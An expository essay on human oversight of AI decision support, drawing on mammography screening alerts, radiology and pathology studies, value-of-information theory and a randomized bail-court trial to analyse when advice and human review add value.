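# Human oversight and AI decision support: what agreement and disagreement are worth, and what they cost

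## Decision support, human oversight and the cases of agreement and disagreement

A decision support system gives a prediction, a flag or a recommendation to a person, who makes the decision. Hospitals, courts and banks use them. Much of the argument about these systems concerns what happens when the person's judgment differs from the system's output. One example comes from breast cancer screening in Germany, where two radiologists each read every woman's mammograms. Some of them use Vara MG, an image-viewing program with a feature called the safety net. The radiologist reads the scan first. If she files it as normal but the program has rated it highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspect region, and she must accept or reject the alert.

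*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used the program. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077 and rejected it in 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for more tests and 204 diagnoses of breast cancer. Screening might have found some of these cancers without the alert, because the other radiologist may have caught them, and one suspicious reading is enough to send a case to a consensus conference. Still, in all 204 cases, a radiologist who had read the scan as normal looked again because of the alert and correctly changed her reading.

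Nothing happens to the woman in this example until somebody decides. This distinguishes decision support from automation, where the system's output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, place the boundary between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it proceeds unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. An operator who falls asleep therefore halts the process at level 5 but lets it run at level 6, so her role differs in kind even though the levels are adjacent.

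Human oversight is the broader term, covering any arrangement in which a person can accept, change or reject a system's output. Some writers define it more narrowly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reserve it for a deliberate activity in which people are assigned to monitor the system and intervene, and they judge its success by how far it reduces harm. For Baum and Laux, someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking is part of the process but oversees nothing. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition of "human in the loop", which requires only that human input be kept in the process "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. The broad sense has the advantage of leaving open whether the oversight does any good.

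### Three arrangements

In many workplaces, the person sees the system's output alongside the case, before judging it. Radiologists call such a program a concurrent reader, and *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* tested software in that role. Vara MG's other feature also gives its advice first. It tags the scans it rates least suspicious as "normal" (59.4% of scans in the group that used it), and the tag appears in the worklist before the radiologist opens the scan.

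The safety net reverses the order, so the person decides first, then sees the advice and may revise the decision. Psychologists who study advice call this a judge-advisor system and like it because it records both the first and the final answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for instance, participants made eight financial decisions. Each time, they chose an option, rated their confidence, and then saw either advice or the message "No advice available". They then saw the same scenario again, with their first choice filled in, and could confirm or change it.

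Alternatively, the system acts and a person can stop it. Baum and Laux give the example of an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. The robots navigate and pick items without her, and she intervenes when she thinks it necessary, based on her own sense of the warehouse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the tradeoff between approving every decision and monitoring the system. Approval gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. Monitoring keeps the speed but depends on the person's vigilance, which fades. One machine can combine these arrangements. A self-driving car might ask its driver to confirm a lane change, reroute around traffic unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency before anyone could object.

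### Right, wrong and switching

A person's initial judgement is what she decides, or would decide, before seeing the system's advice. Agreement means the advice matches this judgement, and disagreement means it does not. Neither word implies that the system believes anything. A helpful switch is a change from a wrong initial judgement to right advice, and a harmful switch is a change from a right initial judgement to wrong advice. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows cancer, the initial judgement and the advice can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

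| Initial judgement | System's advice | Relation | If the person follows the system | If the person keeps to her own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agreement | No change, right answer | The same |
| Right | Wrong | Disagreement | Harmful switch | She avoids the system's error |
| Wrong | Right | Disagreement | Helpful switch | Her own error stands |
| Wrong | Wrong | Agreement | No change, wrong answer (false confirmation) | The same |

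If a person and an AI system disagree on a question with only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, but the person does not know which. If they agree, both may be wrong, and then nothing in the situation prompts anyone to look again.

The German alerts all fall in the two rows of disagreement, since the program shows an alert only to a radiologist who has read the scan as normal. The 204 accepted alerts that led to a cancer diagnosis were helpful switches. The other 873 accepted alerts led to no cancer diagnosis. If those women were in fact healthy, these were harmful switches, meaning only that a right answer became a wrong one. In 536 of these cases no recall followed. In the other 337, the woman went through further tests unnecessarily, which is much less bad than a missed cancer, so a simple count of switches in each direction is a poor measure of the alerts' value. The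 1,156 rejected alerts are harder to sort, because a woman who isn't recalled has no biopsy, and a radiologist who wrongly rejects an alert may not learn of it for years.

Researchers use several names for these events. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls a harmful switch "over-reliance" and a helpful one "correct AI reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for any acceptance of wrong advice, even by people who would have been wrong without it. Medical writers use "negative consultation" for cases where wrong advice overturns a right judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reported a negative consultation rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimates available.

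Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give the idea of following a system a formal definition. Write *h* for the person's own recommendation, *s* for the system's and *a* for the final decision. The level of reliance is then

Pr(*a* = *s*, given that *s* ≠ *h*),

the probability that the person goes with the system in the cases where the two differ. The condition matters. Where the two match, a final decision in line with both is just what one would see from a person who trusts the system completely, and also from one who ignores it.

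Yes-or-no decisions are the best place to start because the accounting is exact, but many decisions have more than two answers. Two sides can then disagree and both be wrong. People can also move part of the way towards advice. Researchers measure this by the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. A pathologist who starts at 40% tumour cells, sees a program's 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. If her first estimate was already 60%, the formula divides by zero, so here too the advice's influence can't be measured when the two agree. Advice can also influence decisions without recommending an answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of the program named treatment plans to avoid. When it wrongly warned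 against good plans, participants chose those plans in 4.1% of decisions, down from 15.5%. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) watched 25 physicians think aloud over sepsis cases and concluded that the usual picture of a user who accepts or ignores a recommendation is too narrow.

### When nobody records the initial judgement

The accounting requires the radiologist's initial judgement, which often goes unrecorded in ordinary work. A radiologist who opens a scan tagged "normal" and files it as normal may have reached that view herself or gone along with the tag. Eisemann and colleagues report a median reading time of 16 seconds for tagged scans and 30 seconds for scans that the program left unclassified, which could mean that radiologists skimmed the tagged scans or that those scans were easier. Even with the safety net, the first reading is not fully independent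 of the program, because the radiologist can see that the program did not tag the scan as normal.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how much apparent agreement is compliance. In its experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the program's output together with the X-ray, and eight gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. The first group's final diagnoses matched the program on 91% of findings and the second group's on 89%. The program flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would also have matched it on 89%. When the program flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The groups were small and this difference is only weakly significant.

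A more telling comparison in the same data is between findings just below and just above 60% confidence, the level at which the program raised a flag. Findings on either side of that line should be much alike. Radiologists in the advice-first group reported 20% of those just below it and 48% of those just above. Radiologists who committed themselves before seeing the flags reported 25% and 40%. Some of this smaller jump probably reflects real differences between the X-rays, because these radiologists seldom changed anything after seeing the flags. The extra jump in the advice-first group is therefore a better estimate of the flag's own effect than the full jump.

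Asking people for an initial judgement changes the behaviour under study. The radiologists who gave their own diagnosis first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the program differed, and they agreed with it less often whether it was right or wrong. Researchers can instead have people judge the same cases in separate sessions, as Rosbach and colleagues did, but people do not always judge the same case the same way twice. In the prostate study, radiologists' agreement with their own scores had a kappa of about 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) with or without the program, so some apparent switches between sessions are noise.

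Where the system acts by default, even less is visible. An operator who checked an action and was satisfied with it leaves no trace, and neither does an operator who wasn't paying attention.

### Why keep a person

In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the program alone was right on 94% of findings, while radiologists working with it were right on 90% to 91%. If that result holds, there must be a reason to keep the radiologist. Writers on oversight give four reasons, which are easy to confuse.

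People can catch errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding versions of this: taking over when the system fails, spotting and overriding wrong outputs, and working with the system so well that the pair does better than either alone. People can also bring information that the system lacks. A judge who sees a risk score also has the arguments in the case and her own impressions of the defendant, and a doctor may know things about a patient that don't appear on any scan.

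The other two reasons would hold even if the person improved no decisions. One is that people affected by a decision may want reasons from somebody able and obliged to give them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists accountability as an ethical ground for oversight, alongside the practical ground of catching failures and the legal ground that the EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems. The other is that institutions want someone to be responsible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop partly to aviation, where the user's job was to prevent unintended harm, and partly to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the job was to authorise consequential actions.

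One person may serve some of these purposes and fail at others. Someone who signs off on everything gives the institution someone to blame but catches no errors. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably malignant. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify forgoing a biopsy, and she is liable for the delay if the tool is right. Toro-Tobon objects that this shifts responsibility for the tool's safety from its developers to doctors. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

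Three questions remain. How much is the advice worth if it has value only when it can change a decision? How well can the person judge whether to accept it? Who is responsible for the result?

These cases also arise outside medicine. A judge who sets bail may see a score for the risk that the defendant will be arrested again. Since she had the score from the start, nobody can say what she would have decided without it, and if she detains the defendant, nobody learns whether he would have been arrested again. A loan officer typically gets a credit score with no explanation and little other information to check it against, and an officer who merely passes the score on may be deciding very little. Baum and Laux point to the case of the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score can itself count as an automated decision.

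The operator of a group of surveillance drones may let them choose their own routes and intervene only when something looks wrong. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, includes a defence-surveillance case in which national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, so the operator must have more than a veto over them, however capable the system is. But this legal responsibility does not ensure that the operator, who may know the target only through what the system displays, has grounds for refusing a strike.

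## Why advice has value only if it can change a decision

Suppose a doctor would treat a patient whatever a program's output was. The program is then no use to her in deciding on the treatment, however accurate it is. In the 1950s and 1960s, decision theorists turned this idea into a measure called the value of information, which compares deciding now with deciding after a signal arrives. A signal can be anything a person might learn before deciding, such as a test result, a colleague's opinion or a system's flag.

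### The value of information

Write *d* for an act, *w* for the unknown state of the world, and *U*(*d*, *w*) for how good the result is if she does *d* and the world is *w*. If she decides now, the best she can do is pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. If she waits for the signal *S*, she can pick a different act for each signal she might get. The value of the signal is the difference between the two plans:

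V(*S*) = E[ max over *d* of E(*U*(*d*, *w*), given *S*) ] − max over *d* of E(*U*(*d*, *w*)).

E stands for an expected value, and the outermost E averages over the signals she might receive.

Suppose the same act is best after every possible signal. Then it is also the best act without a signal, and its expected utility averaged over the signals equals its expected utility without one. The signal's value is the difference between these two quantities, so the signal has no value for this decision, even if it is very accurate and changes her probabilities a good deal.

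*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists three measures of a signal's value: the expected gain in money (Schlaifer, 1959), the expected gain in utility (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) and the buying price, which is the most a person should pay for the signal (Howard, 1967). The paper advises against using the utility measure to compare information across different decisions when attitudes to risk matter. The choice of measure makes no difference for a signal that can't change the decision, because its value is zero under all three.

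Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984) considers a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without knowing either, the company does best to bid 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Howard calculates the most it should pay to learn each number before bidding. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would double it by adding 27/96.

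Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, though the bid is only twice as uncertain, because the company can use that knowledge better. If it learns its cost, it moves its bid somewhere between 1 and 1.5 and still doesn't know whether it will win. If it learns the rival bid, it can bid just below it, or stay out when the price is too low. Knowing both adds 29/96, slightly more than the two separate gains combined, so one piece of information can make another more useful. No real study provides perfect information, so Howard treats these figures as ceilings on what a company should spend on finding out.

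### The treatment threshold

Often a doctor can only treat or not treat, and the choice depends on whether the probability of disease is above a single threshold. Suppose treating a sick patient gains 4 units of benefit, treating a healthy one loses 1 through side effects, and not treating counts as zero. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, or 5*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 20%. This is the treatment threshold, and a signal has value for the treatment decision only if it can move the probability across it.

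Suppose a program flags 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of healthy patients unflagged (its specificity). The table gives the total benefit for 1,000 patients in two groups, one where the disease is fairly rare and one where it is common.

| Policy | 10% of patients are sick | 80% of patients are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | −500 | 3,000 |
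| Treat the flagged patients only | 270 | 2,860 |
| Value of the flag, used well | 270 | 0 |

When 10% of patients are sick, a doctor without the program should treat nobody. The program flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Treating everyone it flags gains 360 units from the sick patients and loses 90 from the healthy ones. A flag raises a patient's probability of disease from 10% to 50%, well over the threshold for treatment.

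The program is equally accurate in the group where 80% are sick, but there she should treat everybody. A flag raises the probability of sickness to 97%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 31%, which is still above the 20% threshold for treatment. If she followed the program instead, she would spare 180 healthy patients the treatment but withhold it from 80 sick ones, leaving her patients 140 units worse off overall than without the program.

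A signal can be valuable even if it leaves most decisions unchanged. In the 10% group, 820 of the 1,000 patients get no flag, and the doctor does for them what she would have done anyway. All of the value comes from the other 180, but nobody could have identified them beforehand. German radiologists accepted the safety net's alert in only about 0.4% of the examinations read with the program, and some of those women had cancer. A low rate of changed decisions is therefore not evidence of low value, because value depends on whether some output would have changed the decision.

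Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, turned this reasoning into a rule for ordering tests. Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor withholds treatment without testing. Above a "test-treatment" threshold, she treats without testing. She tests only in between, where the result will decide whether she treats. For the program in the example, the two thresholds are 2.7% and 69% if getting its output takes no time and adds no risk. If the time or risk amounts to a loss of 0.1 units per patient, the range shrinks to between about 5% and 62%. The flag is worth most, 640 units per 1,000 patients, at exactly 20%, where treating and not treating would otherwise be equally good choices.

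These probabilities are the doctor's own, from before she sees the flag. Two doctors who know different things about the same patient can get different value from the same output, and a doctor who has just read a decisive biopsy report may get none. The threshold matters as much as the probabilities. A text from the National Academies Press describes an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal, and notes that many physicians would think the difference too small to matter. They would be right if the treatment threshold were 20%, because they would treat the patient after either result. If the treatment were a dangerous operation with a threshold of 80%, the same test would determine which patients have the operation.

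The analysis is more complicated for systems that produce a score but show only a flag. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the usual thresholds assume a fixed sensitivity and specificity, as if every test had two possible results. Many tests give graded results, and the best cut-off then depends on how probable the disease was before the test. Ignoring this makes tests look less useful than they are. In the 80% group, a missing flag divides the odds of disease by nine, but the doctor would stop treating only if the odds were divided by more than 16. The lowest scores might well lower the odds that much, in which case showing only a flag withholds information that could change these patients' treatment.

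### Free information and bad use of it

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected utility. The loss of 140 units may seem to conflict with this theorem. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. After each possible signal, the best act is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without the signal, because she can always ignore it. She therefore does at least as well on average, and if there is any chance that the signal will make a different act better, she gains on average.

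The idea is older than Good's paper. Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954, and according to Skyrms, two unpublished manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s contain another. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence, as when a radiologist half sees a shadow and thinks a tumour more likely without learning any definite fact.

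Skyrms notes that the proof assumes that getting the information does not disturb the thing it is about. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. The theorem also fails in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which counts a person's own choice as evidence about the state of the world. More relevant here, the proof assumes that the person knows she will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who revises his probabilities perfectly and then picks the worst available act.

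The doctor who obeys the flag in the 80% group is a milder case of the same thing. An ideal doctor would get 3,000 units with or without the flag. The obedient doctor loses 140 because she follows a bad rule for using the flag, not because the information itself is harmful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly defines the value of a system's output by what a person could achieve by using it optimally, and notes that real people may misread it or give it too much or too little weight. Good's theorem therefore guarantees that there is some way to use a free decision support system without harm, which may be to ignore it, but not that people will use it that way.

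The theorem is also about averages. In the 10% group, following the flag means treating 90 healthy patients and leaving 10 sick ones untreated, yet it is still the best of the three policies. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that good decisions by AI tools and clinicians alike can lead to bad outcomes. If a doctor changes a decision because of advice and the patient is harmed, that one case does not show that the doctor was wrong to take the advice.

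### The value of advice and the value of oversight

The value of information assumes the best possible use of a signal. Measuring a system's value to actual users requires counting how they respond to its advice. Let *a* be the share of cases in which only the system is right, and *b* the share in which only the person is right. Let *s* be the rate at which the person switches to the system's answer in the first group, where switching helps, and *t* the rate in the second, where it harms.

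Working together, the person and the system get right all the cases that both had right, plus *as* from helpful switches, plus *b*(1 − *t*) from cases where she rightly stood firm. The person alone gets the shared cases plus *b*. The system alone gets the shared cases plus *a*. Subtracting gives

value of advice = *as* − *bt*

value of oversight = *b*(1 − *t*) − *a*(1 − *s*).

The value of advice is the number of wrong decisions it corrects minus the number of right decisions it makes wrong. The value of a person's oversight is the number of system errors she rejects minus the number of times she keeps her own wrong answer when the system is right.

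The next table applies this to 1,000 cases. The person and the system are both right in 740, only the system is right in 160, only the person in 60, and neither in 40. The person alone is therefore right in 800 cases and the system alone in 900. The last four columns show how many right answers the pair gives under different patterns of switching.

| Cases | Number | She never switches | She always switches | *s* = 0.7, *t* = 0.4 | *s* = 0.9, *t* = 0.4 |
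|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 740 | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| Only the system right | 160 | 0 | 160 | 112 | 144 |
| Only the person right | 60 | 60 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Right answers** | | 800 | 900 | 888 | 920 |
| **Value of advice** | | 0 | 100 | 88 | 120 |
| **Value of oversight** | | −100 | 0 | −12 | 20 |

With *s* at 0.7 and *t* at 0.4, the person does much better with the system than without it (888 against 800), but the system would have done better alone. This is common. For the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study, the value of oversight was minus 3 to minus 4 points.

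The formulas assume that the question has only two answers, that the person never switches when the system agrees with her, and that every error is equally serious. The last assumption is the most likely to mislead. Suppose that each of the 60 cases where only the person is right is worth 4 units and each of the 160 where only the system is right is worth 1. With *s* at 0.7 and *t* at 0.4, the helpful switches gain 112 units and the harmful ones lose 96, so the value of advice falls to 16. The value of oversight becomes 144 − 48 = 96. A hospital that only counted right answers would conclude that the doctor was making the program's results worse, but with these stakes she is more valuable than the program.

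The formulas also take the person's initial judgement as fixed. If she looks less carefully because she expects the program to catch her mistakes, *a* and *b* change, and comparing her final answers with her first answers won't show the harm. Her final answers should instead be compared with those she would have given without the program.

### The apparent dilemma

The system's advice is worth nothing if the person never changes her decision because of it, but her oversight is also worth nothing if she always adopts the system's answer. Adopting its answer more often therefore seems to make the system more valuable and the person less so, and one of them always appears to be unnecessary.

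The formulas show why this is wrong. Subtracting the value of oversight from the value of advice cancels all the terms with *s* and *t* and leaves *a* − *b*, which is 100 cases in every column of the example. Both values measure the pair's score from different starting points (800 for advice, 900 for oversight), so whatever raises one raises the other by the same amount. When *s* goes from 0.7 to 0.9, both values rise by 32. The person switches more often, and her oversight is worth more because all the extra switches are helpful.

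A person who can't tell the cases apart does face this dilemma. Suppose she switches at the same rate whether or not the system is right, so that *s* = *t*. The value of advice is then *s*(*a* − *b*) and the value of oversight is (1 − *s*)(*b* − *a*). Since *s* and 1 − *s* can't be negative, the two values can't both be positive. Her oversight is worth zero or less if the system is more accurate, and the advice is worth zero or less if she is. The pair's score is an average of the two separate scores, with weight *s* on the system's and 1 − *s* on hers, so it can't exceed the better of the two. If she switches in half of all disagreements, for example, the pair scores 850, halfway between 800 and 900.

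To beat both, she must switch more often when the system is right than when it is wrong. But *s* greater than *t* is not enough, as the 888 shows. When the system is more accurate than she is, the pair beats it only if *b*(1 − *t*) is larger than *a*(1 − *s*). With *t* at 0.4 in the example, *s* has to be above 0.775. Even if she never made a harmful switch, *s* would have to be above 0.625, because the system alone is right in many more cases than she alone is. The better the system is relative to the person, the more discerning she has to be to justify her place on grounds of accuracy. If she discerned perfectly, the pair would score 960, because neither she nor the system had the right answer in the remaining 40 cases.

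### Information that the other side lacks

If a person has only two conflicting answers and the knowledge that the system is right more often, her best policy is to follow it every time, which scores 900 but means she adds nothing. To do better, she needs evidence that differs between the 160 cases and the 60. She might know that the system does badly on blurred scans, or that this patient has a condition missing from the record. She might also notice that the system is more reliable when it flags something than when it doesn't, and treat the two kinds of disagreement differently.

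A system's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add to a person's decisions. Suppose another system is also right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, but its errors overlap more with the person's. Both are right in 790 cases, only the system in 110, only the person in 10, and neither in 90. With the same switching rates that gave 920 before (*s* = 0.9, *t* = 0.4), the person and the system together are right in 895 cases, fewer than the system alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes the same point about benchmarks. A higher score on a fixed test is evidence that the system's output is worth more by itself, but for a system that assists people, what usually matters is the joint value of the output and the information the person already has.

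Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much a system's predictions can add to people's decisions. They calculate the best payoff an ideal agent could get from knowing only the decisions people made without help, and then the best payoff from knowing the system's predictions as well. The difference is an upper limit on the value of the advice. The same calculation, starting with the system's predictions and adding people's decisions, gives an upper limit on the value of oversight.

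The researchers tested the measure on 421 people, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. People saw six features of each house, but two were disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and had their numbers rescaled so that people could learn little from them. One model used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could read. The two models had similar average errors, 14.3% and 14.5%. But by the researchers' measure, the model with the disguised features could improve people's own guesses more than twice as much (4.6 percentage points of error against 2.0).

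People's average error fell slightly more with that model (6.2 points) than with the other (6.0). Both falls can exceed the calculated values because the calculation starts from ideal use of people's first guesses, and people don't use them ideally. When the screen highlighted the features through which the model added something to human guesses, the falls were 6.9 and 5.3 points. So the measure identified the more useful model, but people didn't use most of the difference in information until the highlighting drew their attention to it. The researchers had built the missing information into the task, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

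Their reanalysis of an older deepfake study, in which more than 5,000 people judged whether videos were genuine, is more discouraging. The model's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the predictions carried only about 30%, which means that much of the useful information in the predictions was missing from people's final decisions.

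In a third analysis, of chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that each of five image models provided information missing from radiologists' written reports, and that the reports provided information missing from each model. Such a result would support keeping both. But the task was to predict blood test results, and radiologists don't write their reports for that purpose, so the comparison probably favors the models.

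### Value without a changed decision

One objection is that people value decision support for more than its power to change their decisions. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, criticize researchers for fixating on whether clinicians accept or reject a system's output. Designers also want these systems to save time and make care more consistent. A wrong diagnosis from a program may still prompt a doctor to order a test or an early follow-up that turns out to help. Some clinicians use a program's explanations to justify a decision to colleagues.

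Most of these benefits do come from changing a decision, though not the one the researchers were studying. Ordering a test and scheduling a follow-up are both decisions. If the "normal" tag in the German screening programme led radiologists to spend less time on a scan, it changed their decision about how long to look, even when the diagnosis stayed the same. Care becomes more consistent only if some doctor treats some patient differently than she otherwise would have. An explanation that helps to win over a colleague changes what the colleague does. When no decision is left to change, the benefit disappears. Sivaraman and colleagues observe that advice may be superfluous if it appears after the doctor has entered the order.

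Reassurance can have value even when the flag can't change the treatment, as in the group where 80% are sick. Suppose a nervous doctor would normally order a further scan for each of these patients, at a cost of 0.2 units, although no result would stop her from treating. The flag reassures her, so she skips the scan for the 740 flagged patients, and this change in her decision saves 148 units. But a doctor who had worked out her threshold would have skipped the scans without any flag. The flag is still worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker, and its value to this doctor comes from correcting her mistake.

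Reassurance can have value even when it changes no decision. For example, a patient may sleep better after a clear result. The formula leaves this out because *U* depends only on what people do and how the world is. If *U* also included feelings, it would have to count dread as well as comfort, and Good's theorem would no longer hold. Some people decline a free test for an untreatable disease, and they need not be making a mistake. The thesis that advice has value only if it can change a decision is about advice as a guide to action, and comfort is an exception to any broader version.

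The thesis that advice has value only if it can change a decision has some force if people must name the decision beforehand and say which output would lead to which act. If they could name it afterwards, they could count any effect on conduct whenever a system failed to change the decision it was bought for, and the thesis would mean only that advice must make a difference to be worth something. A hospital that wants a program for speed can measure reading times and check whether faster readings miss more cancers. A hospital that wants it for reassurance has to say what its doctors will stop doing once they feel reassured. The program's accuracy alone does not give either hospital a reason to buy it.

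The same demand applies to oversight. If a person follows the system every time, an institution may still keep her because somebody has to answer for the decision, but it should not claim that she catches the system's mistakes.

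## How often people change their decisions, and whether the changes help

Whether a system improves people's decisions depends on how often they switch to its answer when it is right and how often when it is wrong. Researchers can count switches by asking the same person twice. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. They answered questions about risk and treatment, read advice from the language model GPT-4, and then answered again.

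This before-and-after design shows every switch and its direction, but people can also change their minds on a second look without any advice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice in one day, the second time with a language model's help. They couldn't consult books or websites between the rounds, so outside reading can't explain an improvement, but thinking about the case for longer might. A control group that diagnosed the cases twice without advice would show how much of any improvement came from the second look.

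Researchers can instead randomly assign which people get advice, or which cases come with it, and compare the results. The two groups are then alike on average, so in a large sample a difference between them probably comes from the advice. Each case needs only one decision, so nobody has a first answer to defend. The drawback is that this design doesn't show which decisions the advice changed. If advice corrects 8% of decisions and spoils 6%, a randomised study shows only a gain of 2 percentage points. That net figure is the value of the advice, which is usually what a hospital or court wants to know, but it doesn't show how well people told good advice from bad.

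### Why raw agreement proves little

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that an agreement rate can be misleading without a comparison group. At a first hearing there, a judge either requires cash bail or releases the arrested person on a signature, with no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local policy to produce a recommendation. The trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw the recommendation in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

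Judges who saw the recommendation decided in line with it 75.5% of the time, compared with 69.9% for judges who had not seen it, according to the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The advice therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points, and the rest of the agreement would have happened without it.

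| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Release on a signature | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

Judges became stricter where the PSA recommended strictness and more lenient where it recommended leniency, so the overall bail rate barely changed. Someone who looked only at that rate would have thought the judges were ignoring the PSA.

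### When the decision hides the outcome

We can tell whether these shifts helped only if we know which people would have misbehaved if released on a signature. When a judge requires cash bail instead, nobody learns what that person would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment avoids much of it.

Suppose 2,000 people are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and judges see a recommendation for only one group. Without the recommendation, judges release 750 people, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. With it, they release 740, of whom 605 behave well and 135 don't, so mistaken releases fall by 15. Because the split was random, about the same number of people in each group would behave well if released. Judges who see the recommendation release five more of these people, so five fewer must face unnecessary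 bail. Total errors therefore fall by 20, although nobody knows how many unnecessary bail decisions there were in either group.

The method is valid only if the arrested person does not behave differently because the judge saw a score, and if judges do not apply what they learned from scored cases to unscored ones. The researchers used only first arrests to make the second condition more plausible.

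Comparing the judges with the PSA alone is harder, because the PSA never decided a case. When a judge releases someone, the person's later conduct shows whether release was right, whatever the PSA recommended. When the judge and the PSA both favor bail, they are either both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining cases are those where the judge required bail and the PSA recommended release, 89 in one group and 70 in the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider the best and worst possible outcomes for these cases, which gives a range for the difference between judge and PSA.

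### What happened in the bail courts

The recommendations did not significantly change the judges' error rate for any of the three kinds of misconduct. The PSA alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have behaved well. A large language model deciding in the judge's place also did worse. The analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, uses interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues offer it as an illustration of their method.

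The finding against the PSA depends heavily on how errors are weighted. The main comparison treats an unnecessary bail and a mistaken release as equally bad. Only about 5% of the people in the data went on to commit a new violent crime, while the PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases and judges required it in about 25%. Suppose the 5% would be much the same if everyone were released. Then even if the PSA had recommended bail for every future violent offender, its 36% would include about 31% who didn't need it. Judges would be wrong in at most about 30% of cases, even if they had required bail for none of those offenders. So the PSA was almost certain to make more errors than the judges on this outcome, however well it predicted violence. Someone who thinks a violent crime is far worse than an unnecessary bail could rank the PSA and the judges differently, and the researchers' method allows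 for other weights.

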